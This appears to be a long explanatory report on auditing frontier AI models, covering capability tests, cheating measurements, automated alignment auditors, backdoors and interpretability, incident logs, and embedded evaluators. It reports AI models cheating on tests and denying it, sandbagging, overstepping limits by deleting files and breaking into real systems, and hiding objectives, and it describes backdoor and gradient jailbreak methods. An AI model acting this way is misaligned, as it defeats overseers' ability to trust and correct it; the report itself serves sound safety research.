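The test without safeguards is a dangerous-capability test, which estimates how much harm a model could do if someone wanted it to, or if it acted by itself. Testers first work out which steps an attack would involve and which of those steps currently stop people. They then write safe tasks that require similar skills. In biology, for example, they might ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure for a harmless organism.

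AISI described a sequence of such tests in 2024, from cheap to expensive:

- **Automated questions and tasks**, which a tester can finish in a few days. Another model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme.
- **Tests with more human effort**, which take one or two weeks. Testers adjust the set-up to the model and read individual successes and failures.
- **Full expert red teaming and "uplift" studies**, which can take several weeks. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with AI and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the difference shows how much the AI adds.

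A worrying result at one level triggers testing at the next. But a cheap test may miss an ability, and then the expensive test is never run. AISI itself called it an open question how well the cheap tests substitute for the others.

Testers can easily miss an ability because a model's score depends heavily on the "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded only 5% of the time. Other researchers built a better harness, and the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The number of tokens a model can use also affects its score. OpenAI's guidance cites a test in which AISI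 raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, which improved performance by up to 59%, and the models were still improving at the highest budget.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. The claim about upper bounds is logically correct, but a model's failure on a test can still be evidence that it lacks an ability. Say an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 15%. If the test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the chance drops to about 2%. In general, if *p* is the initial probability that the model has the ability and *e* is the probability that the test would reveal it if so, the probability after a failure is *p*(1 − *e*) ÷ (1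 − *pe*).

But nobody knows *e*. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out everything a model can do. For misuse, they accept that testers need only be better than potential attackers at this, which is hard against a government but plausible against amateurs. They worry more about a model that acts by itself, since it might use abilities that no tester thought to look for.

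OpenAI's guidance tries to make the uncertainty visible. It asks evaluators to say which of three claims they are testing:

| Claim | Suitable set-up |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | The strongest harness and budget a capable user would reasonably have |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and comparable harnesses |
| The safeguards resist attack | The strongest credible attack on a stated budget |

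If a model keeps improving as the budget grows, OpenAI wants evaluators to report its score as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because an attack that works one time in 20 may still be cheap. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and it asks evaluators to include its own coding tool, Codex, in their tests. However, most of its advice would make its models look more dangerous.

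### Where to set the threshold

To act on a test score, a company must have decided in advance which results would be alarming, so companies set thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. This wording is sensible when tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it puts the burden on the developer to show that the model lacks the ability.

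Companies haven't always told readers which test results would have changed their conclusions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. None fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's ability, and none specified a result that would have disproved the company's conclusion.

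Small choices in testing and reporting made a large difference to how dangerous a model appeared. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was about level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which it asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers asked them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

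### The UK's hardest simulated network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a test that shows both the power and the limits of this method. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems.

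| | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. This is strong evidence of capability, although a model with a true success rate of only 78% would do the same about 5% of the time. Failures need more careful interpretation, because a model that succeeds one time in 20 would fail 12 runs in a row more often than not. At $168 a run, that model would still produce a successful attack for about $3,360 on average.

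The test shows that the two models could break into this network without human help, but it is much weaker evidence that they could break into a real company's. Zorz (2026) lists AISI's caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Nobody was defending the network, some of its protections were switched off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services most organisations use. But AISI also cautions that the models might be more successful with a larger budget, a better harness or a human helper.

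AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result corresponds to the "before" test that Bowen and colleagues called for. For the "after" test, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is therefore harder to misuse, but anyone who succeeded would have a much more capable hacking tool. Neither number alone is enough to determine whether the risk rose or fell.

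An earlier outside test was more reassuring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Zero Energy was hardened, and the same model solved it every time. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the targets differed and the configuration error may have helped. But a company that had treated Irregular's result as an upper limit on the model's abilities would not have expected it to solve Zero Energy.

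The results also cast doubt on whether testing can give early warning of dangerous abilities. Developers often look for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two may appear together, or so close together that the next scheduled test comes too late. In April 2026, a model beat AISI's small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two models could beat the hardest network, which OpenAI's previous generation had never done.

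These tests can be dangerous. AISI usually disables safeguards and allows internet access to find out the most a model can do. In one such test, a model accessed the software platform GitHub. The model hadn't escaped, because AISI had given it internet access, but AISI called the incident the clearest case it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception appearing in the real world without specific prompting.

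### When the model cheats

A successful test sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did the task. Models often cheat instead, which is called reward hacking. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the records and threw out the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

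*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often AI models cheat in hacking tests. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Strict instructions and a threat of failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases telling models not to cheat led to more cheating.

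Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In July 2026, AISI found that all five frontier models it examined cheated on cyber tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). OpenAI's guidance asks evaluators to look for cheating every time and report how it affected the score. They should also check for answers the model saw in training, refusals, broken tasks, and deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises a test.

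Cheating inflates measures of ability and is also a safety problem. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An agent that takes forbidden shortcuts at work could do similar damage.

Gray Swan therefore measures cheating directly. Its tracker, launched in December 2026, tests agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, achieves the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large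 file that another team was using without reporting it.

| Model | Runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to sampling error, and the wide spread among Google's models suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Gray Swan also keeps the scenarios private, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them. Small differences are less informative. A model that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheats occasionally in all of them. A company choosing an agent would want to know which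 kind it was getting, because the first model might be safe for the company's purposes or might cheat every day.

The tracker can show that some agents cheat often in Gray Swan's scenarios, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 0.8% of real jobs. Those scenarios aren't a random sample of real jobs, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

### Models that audit other models

Reading more than a thousand records by hand takes a long time, and people can write only so many scenarios. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses other models to do much of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction saying what to test, such as whether a model will help hide a fraud. One model, the auditor, invents a company, plays the user and supplies fake emails and tools. It talks to the model being tested for many turns and can go back and try a different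 approach. A third model, the judge, grades the transcript on 36 qualities, including deception and flattery, so people can read the worst transcripts first.

In Anthropic's first trial, Petri tested 14 models with 111 such instructions. It found cases of deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the safest, roughly level with GPT-5. This result favours the company that built the tool, but anyone can repeat the test.

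The trial also showed that such scenarios can be misleading. Some models tried to report their employer for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. They seem to have responded more to the style of a story about corporate wrongdoing than to any harm in it. Petri can therefore show that a model is capable of some behaviour, but its scores don't measure how often the model would behave that way in a real office.

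Researchers measure how much an automated auditor misses by planting faults and checking whether the auditor finds them. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that a forerunner of Petri found seven of ten planted behaviours. Bloom, a tool the company released in December 2025, has an easier task because the researcher describes the behaviour in advance and Bloom writes scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Bloom distinguished altered models from normal ones for nine of ten planted behaviours. In the tenth case, the normal model showed the behaviour about as often as the altered one.

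*AuditBench* (2026) provides a harder test, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and don't disclose it when asked. An automated investigator did best when it could have other models write a wide variety of questions for the model being audited. However, an auditor that finds seven of ten behaviours planted by researchers may find a smaller share of those that arise by accident, which nobody has described beforehand.

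The judge also makes mistakes. Anthropic compared several models' judgements of 40 transcripts with human grades. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human grades, where 1 would mean an identical order. The other models' judgements matched the human grades less closely, so the choice of judge can change the result of an audit.

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and a judge catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only nine of the 109 flagged transcripts will contain sabotage. A person can read all 109 in a few days. To estimate how many cases the judge missed, the auditor would also have to read a sample of the 9,891 transcripts it passed. Only one of those contains sabotage, so even a sample of 1,000 would probably not include it.

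## Auditing with access to the model and the company

Someone who tampers with a model's training can insert a "backdoor" that, for example, makes the model write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so an auditor who can only query the model has practically no chance of guessing the right one. An auditor who can examine the model's workings or search its training data can look for signs of the backdoor there.

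Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the general case for letting auditors inside. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
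| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes, plus the right to train it further | Stronger attacks, interpretability, further training |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of internal tests | Checks on the company's methods and data, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three types, not a higher level of them. An auditor may have a model's weights without knowing how the company trained it, or have extensive documentation without being able to query the model.

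### What queries can't show

Casper and colleagues find several weaknesses in audits that rely on queries alone. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can't tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model or from a filter placed after it, which makes a difference if someone steals the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

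Google took a different view in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. That may well be true of performance, and Sandvig and colleagues had also expected little from reading code. But a system that performs well on ordinary requests can still have a dangerous backdoor, and an auditor might ask for access to more than source code.

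*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for queries as the minimum that any informative audit needs. Queries give evidence about the system a company actually built, which may differ from the intended system described in its documents. They also work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry less risk of leaking secrets. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, and it leaves open when an auditor needs more than queries.

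### Attacks, further training and interpretability

A model answers a question by combining its fixed weights with the words of the question to compute a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. White-box access lets an auditor read these numbers and calculate gradients, which show how much a slight change to each part of the input would change an output.

Gradients make attacks far more efficient. An auditor might look for 20 tokens that, added to a dangerous request, make the model comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings. The auditor starts with any 20 tokens, uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make compliance more likely, tries the most promising ones and repeats. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence than one that has withstood only queries. A successful attack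 is harder to interpret. The string is often gibberish that no customer would type, so it matters mainly if criminals could find it too. Criminals can sometimes find one by developing the attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on a closed one.

An auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to do so. If it gives accurate instructions after training on a few dozen examples of compliance on other subjects, the information was already in the model and its refusals were hiding it. The examples must not contain the instructions, or the auditor will have taught the model what the test was meant to detect.

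Interpretability researchers try to read what a model knows or intends from its activations. They can test their tools by training a model to keep a secret and checking whether the tool extracts it. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes "activation oracles", language models that Karvonen, Marks and nine co-authors trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. In a game where a model hides a secret word, the oracles recovered 21% of the words, far more than the 4% recovered by the best rival interpretability tool, but still missed about four in five.

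The oracles had also learned from clean versions of the models they were reading. In August 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues reported that the oracles do significantly worse without a safe model to learn from. But an auditor who suspects a backdoor may not have a version of the model that is certainly free of it.

### The search for a hidden objective

A secret word is simple to look for because the investigators know it exists. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what kind of fault to expect.

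The experiment used reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training so that people don't have to. The researchers invented a list of flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them and hide this. The model also began to exploit flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

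Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams noticed odd behaviour, searched the training data, and used an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks the model's activations down into thousands of components, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, so an investigator can see which ideas are active when the model puts chocolate in a recipe. The investigator can then search the training data for any idea that looks suspicious.

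The experiment is good evidence that a determined team with inside access can find a fault nobody described to it. It is weaker evidence that the access made the difference, since only one team lacked it. If access didn't matter and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the query-only team. The aim was also unusually easy to trace because the training data contained documents that explained the flaws, which might not be the case for an aim that emerged by accident.

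White-box tools may not always be better. In the later AuditBench results, the automated investigator did best by asking a wide variety of questions, which needs only black-box access.

Searching the training data can also reveal more ordinary faults, such as benchmark answers in the data or a company's use of private or copyrighted material. Learning how a model was trained can save an auditor a lot of work too. An auditor who had read how the hospital software was trained would have seen that it predicted cost, and known where to look for bias.

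### Incident logs and internal practices

Some risks depend on what a company does with a model, so examining the model won't find them. Apollo Research points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) could do serious damage during that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on whether the company monitors all internal uses and on what staff do when they see something worrying.

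METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR tested internal models, read their raw reasoning and gave each company a private report. The companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it.

An auditor can also learn a lot from incident logs, provided they are complete. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real outside systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the three cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that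 this search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January. The company found them in August while gathering material to share with METR.

Having to hand over the records to METR led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. An outside auditor would want to check both steps, since the scan could have missed an incident that left no web address, and Anthropic relied on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

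### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

An auditor can also examine the developer's reasons for believing that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out such an argument for misalignment. It makes eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
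- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the results of its own alignment tests. Each is meant to show at most that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose the initial chance of misalignment is 10%, and each of four pieces of evidence divides the odds by three. Together they reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But if all four rest on one mistaken assumption, they may be no stronger together than a single piece, which would leave the chance at almost 4%. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that its models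 may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several lines of evidence at once.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

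This is limited reassurance, because a conclusion that rests on what models can't do will stop holding as they improve, and several months is a long time at the present pace. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR got employee-like access, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning much better than its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

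In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February report on the danger of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had far more private data for the corresponding section in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

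The private version of Anthropic's report was more informative than the public one. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

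### Four levels of assurance

People who read that METR has reviewed a company can't easily tell whether METR spent a week on one document or months with the staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the audit rests on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, and mainly about one system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
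| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so auditors working at AAL-2 could conclude that a company is reckless. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at hardware and governance as well as AI systems, and to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example,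 METR could state in its October review that its conclusion lapses above a given level of capability.

AAL-4 is so difficult because, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to detect a batch of transcripts that a company had deliberately left out. Anthropic overlooked a batch even while it was trying to find every incident.

### Ethics-based auditing

An AAL-4 audit could establish that a company is telling the truth without determining whether its actions are right. Ethics-based auditors examine a system against moral principles, which often conflict, rather than against a law or the company's own claims. They need access to the system's users and the people it affects as much as to the software.

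The best-known method is Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021. A team from several fields first agrees on the limits of the inspection and checks for conflicts of interest. It then works through realistic situations in which people would use the system, identifies ethical problems, and relates them to the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, fairness and human oversight. Finally, it discusses the ethical conflicts with those involved and makes recommendations.

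The method separates conflicts that nobody can resolve from those that more money or better technology could remove. The trade-off between privacy and fairness in shared medical models looks removable, since encryption kept fairness steadier, although it required more computing power.

An early case concerned software in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if the caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, but it also raised more false alarms. In a randomised trial, however, its alerts didn't significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. The inspection team therefore had to consider whether dispatchers trusted the alerts and whether the software worked as well for callers who weren't native Danish speakers. The team couldn't have answered either question from the software's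 average accuracy, which doesn't measure trust and can hide differences between groups of callers.

Z-Inspection's weakness is that its results depend on who takes part. Another team, talking to other people, might weigh a missed cardiac arrest against an ambulance sent unnecessarily differently. The method is better suited to exposing a value judgement, such as the hospital software's use of cost as a stand-in for need, than to passing or failing a company.

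### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. This is an important change from the terms of the October review. Anthropic can still require redactions, and METR may tell readers when these affect its findings.

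OpenAI gave its four assessors narrower jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects many of the terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
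| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment; no publishing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Some of these terms are good for outsiders. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research for a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may also explain how redactions weakened its conclusions, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the deal.

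Conversations with staff are more restricted. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to know about the conversation.

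Mowshowitz thinks the programme is valuable but falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Goodfire's role looks more like consultancy than auditing, since it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers make their models safer. That may do more good than another report, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### The risk of capture

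Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may start to adopt their point of view. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

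*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one common source of pressure, but it accepts free access to models and couldn't do this work if the companies withdrew that access.

The main reply to Gyges is that auditors need access to people. Von Arx, one of the critics of OpenAI's terms, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and "tell you what you're missing." An auditor with millions of transcripts needs someone to explain which set is incomplete, which monitor nobody trusts and which test the team quietly dropped. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of an Anthropic risk report, drew on staff interviews and written answers as well as internal documents.

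This reply shows that the contact is necessary, but the contact could still do harm. METR has twice published criticism of the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions, which is some reason to think it hasn't been captured so far. But most of METR's published work came before the team moved in. Capture may also keep evaluators from asking some questions, and a reader of the finished report can't see which questions they didn't ask.

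To reduce the risk, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait for a period before joining a company they have audited or auditing one they have worked for. OpenAI's terms for its assessors cover both points. These rules don't apply to friendships, so it would also help to rotate the evaluators inside the company and have a second group, without social ties to it, check their work. The second group would need tests it can repeat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said of METR's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. None of these measures addresses Gyges's point about authority, because as long as the company can end the arrangement, evaluators have to consider how much criticism it will tolerate.

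### Secrecy and access

Auditors who see more can usually publish less of what they see. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help criminals, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. These reasons can overlap. When Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who wants AI development to slow down might welcome those cuts, but a company that cared only about its lead over rivals would want them too.

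Casper and colleagues argue that developers can give auditors deep access without exposing secrets. An auditor could run any analysis on the model through the developer's computers but not copy the weights, which they call "de facto white-box access". Auditors could also work in secure rooms, under contracts that include penalties for leaks, as in other industries. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team. They also say that boards and sometimes regulators could receive the full report, while the public gets a shorter one.

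These measures protect the company's secrets well, but the public still has to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. METR tried to reduce this problem at Anthropic by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can at least tell which conclusions rest on hidden material, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

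Transluce faces a stricter limit at OpenAI. It will have access to at least one model that the company uses only internally, and Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. If Transluce finds a problem with that model, it can tell OpenAI and the safety committee, but it can't publish the result.

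## Whether safety tests measure safety or general ability

Auditors usually rely on test scores when they report that one model is safer than another, but a test labelled a safety test may not measure safety. A test's "construct validity" is the degree to which it measures the concept it is meant to measure. For example, a maths exam full of long word problems partly measures reading, so a child who reads badly may seem bad at maths.

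The main worry with AI safety tests is that they measure general ability. If the models that do best on a safety test are the ones that do best at everything, an auditor who runs it is repeating the performance audit, and the company already has those results. The case for concentrating audits on harm therefore depends on having tests that measure safety separately from general ability.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

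In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two checks that social scientists still use. Tests of the same concept should agree with each other even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). Suppose a researcher gives several models two honesty tests and one maths test. If the first honesty test ranks the models more like the maths test does than like the second honesty test does, it may be measuring something closer to mathematical ability.

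Researchers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If *dᵢ* is the difference between the *i*th model's two ranks, and there are *n* models and no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *dᵢ*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in mathematics and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in honesty, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

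Neither check is conclusive. Two tests may agree because they share a fault, and two good tests of honesty may disagree because they measure different parts of it.

### Safety tests that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests correlate with general capability. The title means presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

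They first gave each model a single capability score. They took 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If *Bᵢⱼ* is the *i*th model's rescaled score on the *j*th benchmark and *wⱼ* is that benchmark's weight, then

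capability score of model *i* = Σ *Bᵢⱼ* × *wⱼ*.

With two benchmarks that rise and fall together, this is the same as ranking models by their average score. With 12, a benchmark gets more weight if it moves with the others. The single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the single number and each safety test.

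| Safety test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judge everyday moral situations correctly | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resist tricks that people have used to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
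| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (about 0.82). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability.

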